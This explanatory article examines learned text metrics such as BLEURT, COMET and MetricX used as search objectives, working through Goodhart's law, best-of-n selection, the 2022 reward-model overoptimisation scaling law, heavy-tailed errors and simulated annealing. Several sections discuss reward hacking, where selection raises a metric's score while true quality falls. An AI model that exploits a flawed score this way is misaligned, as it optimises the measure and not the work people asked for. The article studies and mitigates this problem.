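# Learned metrics such as BLEURT as search objectives for text generation

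## Learned metrics and how a search uses them

A learned metric is a neural network that scores a machine-written text by predicting the rating a person would give it. BLEURT, which researchers at Google published in 2020, is an early example. Researchers built such metrics to compare finished systems, mostly in machine translation, because human raters are slow and expensive. Because the score takes very little computation, a program can also use it as a search objective, proposing many versions of a text, scoring each one and keeping whichever scores highest.

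The search can get stuck on a mediocre text when no change available to it raises the score, even though better texts exist. It can also find a text that the metric rates well above its real quality. To get unstuck, some programs occasionally accept a lower-scoring text, an idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts fewer such steps as it runs. How often either failure happens depends partly on what the metric learned and from what data.

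### From word overlap to predicted ratings

Older automatic metrics count the words a candidate text shares with a reference, which is a human-written text for the same input. BLEU, introduced in 2002, measures how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and it penalizes candidates that are too short. ROUGE does much the same for summaries.

Suppose the reference is "The committee turned down the plan". The candidate "The panel rejected the proposal" means the same thing but shares only the word "the" with it. "The committee turned over the plan" means something else, but a word-overlap metric scores it higher because it shares five of the reference's six words. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) cites repeated findings that such scores agree poorly with human judgement, especially when the systems being compared are about equally good. A search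 nearly always compares candidates that are close in quality, since two candidates one edit apart rarely differ much.

### BLEURT step by step

Each training example for BLEURT consists of a reference sentence, a candidate sentence and a human rating y. BLEURT starts from BERT, a language model that learned general facts about English by filling in missing words. BERT takes the reference and the candidate together and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, plus a vector v for a marker at the front of the input. A linear layer turns v into a predicted rating, ŷ = Wv + b. Training adjusts W, b and all of BERT's parameters to reduce the average of (y − ŷ)² over the examples.

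Training a learned metric required more human ratings than anyone had. The training set for the 2017 test of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, held 5,360 rated pairs. Sellam and colleagues were particularly worried about two kinds of drift, a change in subject or task and a change in the quality of the text. A metric trained on the clumsy translations of 2015 may be unable to rank the good ones of 2019.

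They addressed this by adding a round of training between BERT's original training and the training on human ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and automatically generated about 6.5 million altered versions. For some, they masked words and had BERT fill the gaps, which changed the wording but kept the sentence fluent. They translated others into another language and back, which tends to produce paraphrases and occasionally a realistic mistranslation. They also deleted random words from some of the results to prepare the metric for truncated or empty output.

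No person rated these pairs. In place of ratings the researchers computed nine signals for each pair and trained BERT to predict all of them at once:

- BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, the last of which compares words by their vectors and so gives credit for synonyms;
- four estimates, from translation models between English and French or German, of how likely one sentence is to come out as a back-translation of the other;
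- a classifier's probabilities that the original entails the altered version, contradicts it or does neither;
- a flag that tells whether back-translation produced the pair.

This training ran for 800,000 steps, followed by 40,000 steps on human ratings. When Sellam and colleagues tried the signals separately, BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation estimates improved the final metric, but the two word-overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE, made it worse. The researchers kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway because other tasks might need them.

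On the 2017 test, BLEURT reached an average Kendall's tau of 62.5, compared with 32.4 for sentence-level BLEU. (On this scale, 100 means that the metric and the raters put every pair of translations in the same order, and 0 means no association.) Without the Wikipedia stage, BLEURT reached 59.8, so that stage added little on ordinary test data. On the noisier 2019 data, the gap was narrower, with BLEURT at 33.8 and BLEU at 22.7.

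The Wikipedia stage mattered far more when Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT mostly on badly rated translations and tested it on well rated ones, making the split steadily more extreme. Without that stage, BLEURT soon agreed with the raters less than BLEU did. The full version stayed ahead of the older metrics until the most extreme split, where it also fell behind. Every metric in the test agreed less with the raters as the test translations got better. This matters for search because a successful search moves towards texts better than most of those the metric learned from. In addition, none of the 6.5 million altered sentences came from a program designed to raise BLEURT's score, so the training did not prepare the metric for that kind of text.

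### What the human ratings are

The ratings come in several forms. The simplest is what WMT calls a direct assessment, in which a rater gives the whole translation one number. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), experts mark each error by type and severity, and the score is calculated from those marks. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual weights as 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Under a third scheme, ESA, the rater marks errors without naming their type, then sets a slider between 0 and 100.

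The weights are conventions. WMT (2026), on the page for its error-detection task, defines a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact and a major one as an error that confuses or misrepresents the meaning. It calculates a quality score by subtracting 2.5 points from 100 for each minor error and 10 for each major one, so a major error now counts as much as four minor ones instead of five. A metric inherits both choices like this and the raters' disagreements from its training data. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* calls human evaluation the gold standard but reports low agreement between annotators, who it says differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency.

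### BLEURT's successors

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) groups BLEURT with COMET and MetricX as metrics built by fine-tuning a language model on human evaluations. The later metrics differ mainly in their inputs and outputs.

- COMET scores a translation from three texts at once: the source, the translation and the reference.
- COMETKiwi works much as BLEURT does, but takes the source in place of the reference.
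- MetricX, from Google, predicts a penalty on a scale from 0 to 25, so that lower is better, as *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) notes.
- xCOMET marks the erroneous stretches of a translation, in the manner of MQM, and also gives an overall score.

By 2025 BLEURT had dropped out of the main comparison, and it is not among the 48 automatic raters that Lavie and colleagues list in that year's WMT task. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose large language model prompted for a score, ranked first in one respect. It agreed best with people about which of two translation *systems* was better (0.849 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, against 0.709 for the 2022 version of COMET).

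Unlike system ranking, search requires choosing the better of two translations of the *same passage*. On this task, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.489 and COMET 0.539, while chrF, which counts shared character sequences, scored 0.554. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and could not fully explain it, though they mention harder source texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages as possible causes. This is only one year's result, but it is a good reason not to choose a metric for search by how well it ranks systems.

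The 2026 results are similar. WMT named xCOMET as a baseline for its error-detection task, alongside four general language models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives average agreement on the 2026 WMT data of 0.746 for chrF and 0.681 for the largest xCOMET. Evaluators that use large language models scored higher than both. The developers ran this comparison to validate their own evaluator, so it is not neutral evidence. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, also reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics at ranking systems. Learned metrics are still in everyday use, however. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), for example, uses xCOMET and MetricX-24 to score translations that a language model has revised.

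### Scoring a text that has no reference

BLEURT compares a candidate with a reference, which makes it awkward to use for generating text. If a good human translation already existed to serve as the reference, there would be little need to generate another.

One way around this is to retrain the metric to take the source instead of a reference, which is called quality estimation (QE). In *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) trained such a metric, BLEURT-QE, on COMETKiwi's training data. On Chinese–English translations, it ordered pairs the same way as human raters about as often as COMETKiwi did (0.523 against 0.516), though its scores correlated less well with the human scores (0.385 against 0.509). Metrics are usually somewhat less accurate without a reference. In the 2025 WMT results, MetricX-25 scored 0.727 at ranking systems with references and 0.681 without them. On single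 passages, it scored 0.539 with references and 0.524 without.

Another way is to use a model's output as a pseudo-reference in place of the human reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does this with many outputs of the same model and keeps the candidate that scores best on average against the others. Evaluation campaigns have also started to accept machine-made references. WMT (2026) announced in its evaluation task overview that the year's references would come from edited machine translation or synthetic generation.

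A poor reference can mislead the metric. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs whose human references had been rated highly with pairs whose references had been rated poorly. In the second group, BLEU's agreement with human judgments was 0.151 lower, while COMET's was only 0.043 lower. COMET may be less affected because it also takes the source as input. BLEURT does not use the source, so its scores against a pseudo-reference are probably less reliable than COMET's, though the comparison did not include BLEURT.

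In research, a third option is to search with the true reference and accept that the experiment is artificial. This can show how a search behaves when the metric has the input its designers intended, but not that the method would work on a new sentence.

### The search loop

Most programs that use a metric to revise a text share one loop. The program produces a new candidate (the proposal) from the current text, scores the candidate, and applies an acceptance rule to decide whether it replaces the current text. The program repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition.

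In LLMRefine, a language model writes a first draft, and a second model lists the draft's errors with their location, type and severity. The language model then uses the list to revise the draft. Xu and colleagues compared rules that accept every revision, accept only a revision that scores higher, or sometimes accept one that scores lower. The loop ends when the error model finds no more errors, or after ten rounds.

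Lavie and colleagues illustrate their task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!". The steps below are invented for this example, and their scores were worked out by hand from the MQM weights. The search uses hill climbing, which accepts a candidate only if it scores higher than the current one.

| Text | Errors | Score | Decision |
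|---|---|---|---|
| I don't speak Spanish! | wrong person (major), wrong language (major), exclamation mark (minor) | −11 | starting text |
| We don't speak Spanish! | wrong language (major), exclamation mark (minor) | −6 | accept |
| We don't speak any Spanish! | the same two | −6 | reject |
| We don't speak Italian. | none | 0 | accept and stop |

Here the scores are correct, so the loop ends with a correct translation. But if the metric tends to miss a lost negation and the third proposal is "We speak Italian," the metric could return 0, indicating no error. The loop would then accept the sentence and stop, even though this fluent translation means the opposite of the source.

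### Evaluating a system and steering one

A metric that misses dropped negations could still be useful for comparing finished systems. If few of their translations drop a negation, the metric's error hardly affects the average scores. But when a search uses the same metric to choose which texts to keep, it can keep those that drop a negation because the metric scores them highly, and an error that was rare in the finished systems can become common in the search's output.

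The objective metric is the one whose score a search or training run tries to raise. Over-optimisation occurs when this score keeps rising while the true quality of the text stalls or falls. Researchers cannot detect this from the objective metric alone, so they check the result with a held-out metric, which played no part in the optimisation. Xu and colleagues, for instance, steered their translations with the error model and then measured them with MetricX.

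Organisers of translation contests already treat this as a practical problem. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among candidates by quality estimation or MBR decoding, and said that a ranking by human raters would replace it. Lavie and colleagues then tested for the effect by recomputing each metric's agreement with people after excluding every system that might have been tuned against a metric. This left mostly general language models and public translation services. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET and from 0.711 to 0.756 for MetricX-25, but barely changed for chrF (0.789 to 0.786), which is an unlikely target for tuning. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, although the remaining systems differ in other ways too, so tuning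 may not account for the whole change.

The same comparison shows how a held-out metric can fail. Three entries from one team, all related to COMET, gained between 0.062 and 0.092. Few translation teams can have tuned against those entries, which suggests that a system tuned on COMET also gets undeservedly high scores on metrics that resemble it. A held-out metric is therefore a stronger check when it shares less with the objective metric in design and training data. *Feedback as an Interface* treats agreement between xCOMET and MetricX-24 as additional automatic evidence only, because both are learned metrics.

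## How selecting the top score also selects the metric's errors

We can model a metric's score M as the text's true quality G plus an error ξ, so that M = G + ξ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this model to study what happens when people select by M because they cannot observe G. A text can score highly because it is good, because the metric overrates it, or both, and a program that keeps the highest-scoring text cannot distinguish these cases.

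Suppose ten translations of a sentence are equally good. Their scores will still differ because the metric's errors differ, and the translation it overrates most will get the top score. This happens even if the ten errors average zero. If the translations also differ in quality, the winner's lead is partly real and partly error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

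### The normal case, with numbers

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Let r be the correlation between score and quality, with both measured in standard deviations above their means across candidates. A candidate with score m then has expected quality r × m. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n candidates independently from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If e(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the selected candidate's expected quality is r × e(n).

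A realistic value for r is about 0.39, BLEURT-QE's correlation with human scores. Xu and colleagues measured it across many source sentences, so the correlation among candidates for one sentence may differ. With 100 candidates, e(n) is about 2.51, so the expected gain in quality is 0.39 × 2.51, or about 0.98 standard deviations. Someone who took the score at face value would expect a gain of 2.51 standard deviations. The last column of the table uses COMETKiwi's correlation of 0.51, from the same comparison.

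| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality, r = 0.39 | Expected quality, r = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.26 | 1.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.50 | 1.96 |

Adding more candidates soon improves quality very little. At r = 0.39, going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises expected quality by only 0.24 standard deviations. Improving the metric helps more. At r = 0.51, about 23 candidates give the same expected quality as 100 do at r = 0.39. These figures are averages, though, and with 100 candidates at r = 0.39, roughly one winner in seven is worse than the average candidate.

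Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, in this model, the top-scoring candidate's expected lead divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. At r = 0.39, quality accounts for r², or about 15 per cent, of the variance in the score, so about 85 per cent of the expected lead, in the metric's own units, is error.

Even so, expected quality never falls in this model. It equals r × e(n), and e(n) always grows with n, so more candidates help as long as r is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that are correlated with quality, provided the two are jointly normal. If quality has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected quality of texts scoring above a high threshold m grows like m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This rises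 with m whenever a + c is positive, which means whenever score and quality are positively correlated to begin with. (Their lemma assumes that a is larger than b, which guarantees this.)

The correlation does shrink among the texts that remain. If r is 0.39 over all candidates, it is only about 0.13 within the top-scoring 1 per cent. The metric can barely rank those candidates, though they are still better on average than the rest. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign".

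### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Applied to a metric for text, they look like this:

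- *Regressional*: the score is an imperfect measure of quality, so selecting for the score also selects for error. The normal case is an example.
- *Extremal*: the score tracks quality over the usual range of texts, but the relation changes at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a metric that learns to prefer longer answers because the longer answers in its training data were better. Past some length, extra words no longer help.
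- *Causal*: the score and quality go together without one producing the other. If careful translators also punctuate neatly, a metric may learn to reward neat punctuation. A search that only fixes commas would then raise the score and leave the mistranslations in place.
- *Adversarial*: someone games the metric deliberately, as a contest entrant could.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, since a person who knows r can discount the score. With r = 0.39, they would read a standardised score of 2.51 as 0.98. This discount corrects the forecast, but the same candidate still ranks first. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change occurs outside the measured range.

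### Errors with heavy tails

Quality can fall as the search considers more candidates only if some assumption of the normal model is wrong. One possibility is that the metric's errors are not normally distributed. If errors are normal, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. If the probability of an error larger than x instead falls as 1/x², doubling x makes such an error only four times rarer. This second distribution has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

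*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses texts that score above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit, assuming that the metric's error is independent of quality. It proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of those texts returns to the average for unselected texts. Enormous scores then almost always result from enormous errors, so they carry almost no information about quality. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

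El-Mhamdi and Hoang found an intermediate case, in which quality is limited to a fixed range and errors are exponentially distributed. Expected quality then rises and levels off, and the correlation among the top texts is exactly zero. With power-law errors, the correlation at the top can turn negative. For such errors they suggest, as a rough guide, keeping at least a share √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates. That is 14 per cent for r = 0.99 and nearly half for r = 0.9. At r = 0.39 the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so if a metric this weak had power-law errors, the rule would not support any selection.

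Selecting for high scores can leave the text worse on average than a random draw only if the metric's errors depend on quality. If they are independent of quality, a better text always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one, however heavy the errors' tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where bad texts have the heaviest-tailed errors and expected quality falls without limit, even though the average error is zero at every level of quality. In a construction by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low quality, and expected quality falls to its minimum. Lighter tails make it fall faster in this case, so tail weight is not a reliable measure of the danger when errors depend on quality.

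Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, which are learned metrics for chatbot answers. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a language model, and also ran an optimiser to find token sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one plot for the random sequences was ambiguous. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. They also think the errors are probably not independent of quality.

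They did not test BLEURT, which learns to predict ratings on a limited scale, so errors many times larger than the normal spread of its scores would be surprising. MetricX's scores also have fixed limits. If quality falls when search selects the translations with the highest scores, the cause therefore seems more likely to be a weak correlation between score and quality on unusual texts than such large errors.

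### Why ordinary correlations say little about the top

This invented example adds a flaw to the normal case with r = 0.39. One candidate in 1,000 has the flaw, which lowers quality by 3 standard deviations and raises the metric's score by 5.

| Candidates | Expected quality without the flaw | Expected quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | about −1.3 |

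A pool of ten candidates almost never contains a flawed text, but a pool of 1,000 contains at least one 63 per cent of the time, and that text usually gets the top score. Yet the flaw lowers the overall correlation between score and quality only from 0.39 to 0.37. On a test set of 1,000 translations, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.03, so a researcher could not reliably distinguish the two metrics, even though they would behave completely differently in a large search.

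A metric's correlation with human ratings is an average over the texts in the test set, nearly all of which come from the middle of the distribution, but best-of-1,000 selection depends almost entirely on the top thousandth. The test texts are also outputs of finished translation systems, so they leave out texts that only a search would produce, such as nonsense that happens to score well. Sellam and colleagues found that even without a search, BLEURT agrees less with raters on better translations.

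A more informative test would have people rate the texts that the search selects at several levels of search effort. This is expensive, which is why much of the evidence on over-optimisation comes from experiments that use a model in place of human raters.

### The scaling law of 2022

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. They then selected answers with a smaller model and scored those answers with the gold model.

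To measure how far selection had moved the output, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of texts before and after selection. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n they calculated it as KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL as the distance, their law for the gold score R is

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The score starts at zero by definition. At first the α term dominates and R rises almost in a straight line. R peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Both α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results with 60,000.

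If the metric's errors were normal, quality would rise roughly in a straight line with d, because for large n the expected maximum e(n) approaches √(2 ln n) and d approaches √(ln n). The βd² term is the departure from that line. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot make quality fall, but they did not test this interpretation separately.

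Distance grows slowly with the number of candidates, so d is 1.9 for 100, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, then under the law the return to zero would come at about 50 billion. A program that samples independently will never reach that point, but one that repeatedly edits its own output might, because each change starts from the last accepted text. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, where each step modifies the model from the step before. They found a different formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), and warned against using KL to compare different methods.

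Larger reward models had smaller β, so over-optimisation hurt less. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger text-generating model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The experiment's main weakness is its gold model, which is a neural network of the same family as the smaller reward models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models might keep the results from transferring to real settings. If the gold model and the smaller ones overrate the same texts, the experiment will understate the damage. The experiment also doesn't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

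### Theory and tests from 2025 and 2026

Khalaf and colleagues asked how the winner's expected quality can change as the number of candidates, n, grows. If we rank every text the model might produce by its score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, best-of-n gives a text at rank u a weight of n × uⁿ⁻¹. A larger n therefore moves weight towards the top. If average quality rises all the way up the ranking, more candidates always help. If it rises and then drops near the top, the winner's expected quality can also rise and then fall as n grows.

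Under their theorem, as n grows, the winner's expected true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem requires independent candidates without tied scores, and a bounded measure of true quality. It is stated for any such measure, which is too broad, because the winner's expected quality can turn twice if average quality rises, dips and rises again along the ranking. The result holds if average quality turns at most once. A developer can then look for the best n by testing a few values, but needs some true quality ratings to test against.

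Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, showed that a fall does not require heavy tails. They consider problems with right and wrong answers, and assume that the scores in each group are normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. With few candidates the averages decide, and with many the spread does. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

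n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²],

where μ is a group's average score, σ its standard deviation, c stands for correct and w for wrong. Suppose the averages are 1 point apart and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1. If right answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, n* is about 260. If theirs is 0.5, n* is only about 7. In terms of the score-plus-error model, the errors are light-tailed, but their spread depends on quality.

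Real scores often show this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had the larger variance. The researchers built a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal curves to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops sampling once the estimated n* has passed. On problems where accuracy eventually fell, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n and used fewer samples. On problems where more sampling kept helping, the rule did not improve accuracy. Using it for translation would require a definition of "right", perhaps a translation with no major error, and scores that separate into two groups.

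The amount of human data used to train a metric also affects how much selection it can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of up to 4 billion and as many as 8,192 candidates per prompt. They increased the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each reward model reached. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

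Their theory gives an upper limit of the same form on the gain, assuming that quality is normally distributed over independent responses and that the people collecting comparisons choose the pairs without knowing their quality. They also recommend letting the KL divergence grow only about as fast as log M. The formula does not apply directly to BLEURT, which learned from ratings of single translations, but a few thousand ratings probably still cannot support an unlimited search.

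Two further results concern the tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) assumes that extreme scores become rarer at least as fast as a stretched exponential, which still allows tails much heavier than those of a normal distribution. The score then grows no faster than a power of log n, so best-of-n avoids the severe failure in which a model gets an enormous score while barely changing its output. This bound does not guarantee any gain in quality. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) concludes that taking the top score is right when the tails are light, and that heavy tails call for caution. Its method adjusts between taking the top score and selecting more cautiously, and the paper reports better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference data.

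MBR decoding averages each candidate's score over many pseudo-references, but drawing more samples still may not improve its choice. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* that improvement is not guaranteed unless the samples meet an independence condition.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as best-of-n uses more candidates. Accuracy kept improving when an estimate of uncertainty was subtracted from each score. This method depends on the uncertainty estimate being high for texts that the metric overrates, since subtracting a low estimate barely changes their scores.

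A simpler remedy is to choose a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues recommend this "soft" best-of-n, which gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large one makes it equivalent to ordinary best-of-n. In their experiments, tuning such settings against true scores reduced the damage. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a smaller gain from soft selection on models that control robots. Across 60 cases with 75 candidate actions each, repeated ten times, no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

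## Hill climbing, local optima and rules that accept worse candidates

Best-of-n draws its candidates independently, but when a program edits a single text step by step, the current text limits what it can reach next. Hill climbing, the simplest search of this kind, continues until no available edit raises the score or the computing budget runs out. The score never goes down, but the search can stop before it finds the best text. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) write in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* that this procedure, which they call iterative improvement, usually gets stuck in a local optimum.

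Suppose a program can produce five drafts of one translation. Each edit turns a draft into the one directly above or below it in this table.

| Draft | Metric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The metric is nearly right about the first four drafts and badly wrong about E. Hill climbing from A moves to B and stops there, because A and C both score lower than B. Draft D is better than B, and the metric scores it higher, but the search can reach D only through C.

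### Local optima depend on the edits

B is a local optimum only because no single edit turns it into D. If one did, hill climbing would leave B under the same metric. In *Plum*, which studies programs that search for better prompts, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2024) explicitly separate the choice of edits from the search algorithm. They define a prompt's neighbourhood as everything that one edit can turn it into.

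*Search and Learning for Unsupervised Text Generation* (Mou, 2023) gives an example of a paraphrase that is reached through a worse sentence. The search starts from "What movie do you like most?" and passes through the clumsy "Which movie do you think best?" Inserting "is the" before "best" then makes the sentence fluent. A metric that rewards fluency would probably score the clumsy version below the original, so hill climbing would reject it before trying the insertion. A program that could replace the whole phrase in one edit would avoid this problem.

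Larger edits, however, produce too many candidates for a program to score them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one word in a 20-word sentence, but about 171 billion ways to replace two at once. Mou's programs therefore sample replacement words, favouring those that give the sentence a higher score.

For some tasks, a small set of edits is enough. In one summarisation method that Mou describes, the program forms a summary from a fixed number of the input's words, kept in their original order, and edits it by swapping a selected word for an unselected one. Choosing 8 words from 30 gives about 5.9 million possible summaries, but each has only 176 neighbours that one swap can reach. Mou reports that hill climbing may work well in a simple search space like this, and uses simulated annealing for paraphrasing and for changing a text's style.

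When a language model proposes the edits, as in LLMRefine, it can rewrite the whole text in one step, so in principle it can produce almost any text. A draft counts as stuck when the model is very unlikely to propose anything better. If each proposal has a 1 per cent chance of improving the draft, ten rounds have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement.

### Simulated annealing

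Simulated annealing accepts some edits that lower the score. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the idea from the physics of cooling. A melted substance can form a regular crystal if it cools slowly. They compared hill climbing to cooling too fast, which leaves defects in the crystal or produces a glass.

If Δ is the candidate's score minus the current text's score, and T is the search temperature, the program accepts the candidate with probability

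min(1, exp(Δ/T)).

An improvement makes Δ positive, so the program always accepts it. When a candidate is worse, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if the number is below exp(Δ/T). The table gives the probability of acceptance for the three downward steps among drafts A to D.

| Step | Drop in score | T = 0.01 | T = 0.05 | T = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
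| B to A | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| D to C | 0.14 | 0.0000008 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The program accepts the step from B to C nearly half the time at T = 0.05, but about once in 55 attempts at T = 0.01. C then leads to D.

At T = 0, the rule becomes hill climbing, except that it accepts a candidate with an equal score, which strict hill climbing rejects. This difference matters for metrics that count errors, since many edits leave the count unchanged, but it matters less for BLEURT, whose scores rarely tie. When T is very large, the program accepts nearly every candidate, so the score has little effect on the search.

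Temperature is in the same units as the score, so T = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to T = 1.25 on MetricX's scale from 0 to 25. MetricX measures errors, so its sign also has to change. Accepting a drop of size s with probability p requires T = s/ln(1/p). For a drop of 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1 and a probability of one half, T is about 0.058.

### Cooling schedules

An annealing program usually starts at a high temperature T and lowers it as it runs. The most common method is geometric cooling, which repeatedly multiplies T by a constant r just below 1. With r = 0.95, T falls from 0.05 to below 0.01 after 32 reductions. A short program in the lecture slides *Metropolis method in the canonical ensemble and simulated annealing* tries a block of moves at each temperature before multiplying T by such a constant.

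Early in the run, the program can accept a large drop in score, such as when a clause has been moved but the words around it have not yet been adjusted. Later it accepts only small drops, which suits single-word changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same order in their own problems, with the broad features of a solution settling at high temperatures and the details at low ones.

The schedule can matter a good deal. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, cite a comparison of three schedules in which solution quality differed by as much as 10 per cent. The task was graph partitioning, which divides a network into two parts while cutting few links.

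### The last text or the best one

When the run ends, the program can return the text it currently holds or the highest-scoring text it has seen. Boese and Kahng, in *Simulated Annealing of Neural Networks*, call these options "where-you-are" and "best-so-far". They point out that proofs about annealing concern the where-you-are result, while practical programs return the best-so-far one.

The best schedule depends on whether the program returns its final solution or the best one it found. Boese and Kahng calculated good 50-step schedules for finding the shortest tour of six cities. The schedule that gave the best final tour cooled steadily, and the best tour found along the way was on average 1.7 per cent longer than the shortest possible. When the program kept its best tour, the best schedule mostly warmed up, because the program could keep exploring until the end without losing that tour.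 Its final tours averaged 10.6 per cent too long, but its best tours averaged only 0.7 per cent too long.

They also trained a small neural network to recognise buried objects from microwave readings, running each schedule 50 times for 16,384 steps. The average error was 0.355 at T = 0 and 0.184 with the best schedule. It rose to 1.108 with a schedule that started far too hot, at T = 150. Rising, constant and falling schedules did about equally well within a suitable range of temperatures, so finding that range mattered more than cooling.

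The program always accepts a candidate that beats the best score so far, because that candidate also beats the current text. If it returns the best text seen, it therefore returns the highest-scoring of all the candidates it has scored, including those it rejected. When the score comes from a learned metric, this favours texts that the metric overrates, as in best-of-n, although the candidates here are not independent draws.

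### The convergence theorem

In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Hajek proved exactly how slowly annealing must cool for its probability of success to approach 1 as the search continues. The theorem applies to a finite set of texts in which edits can lead from any text to any other.

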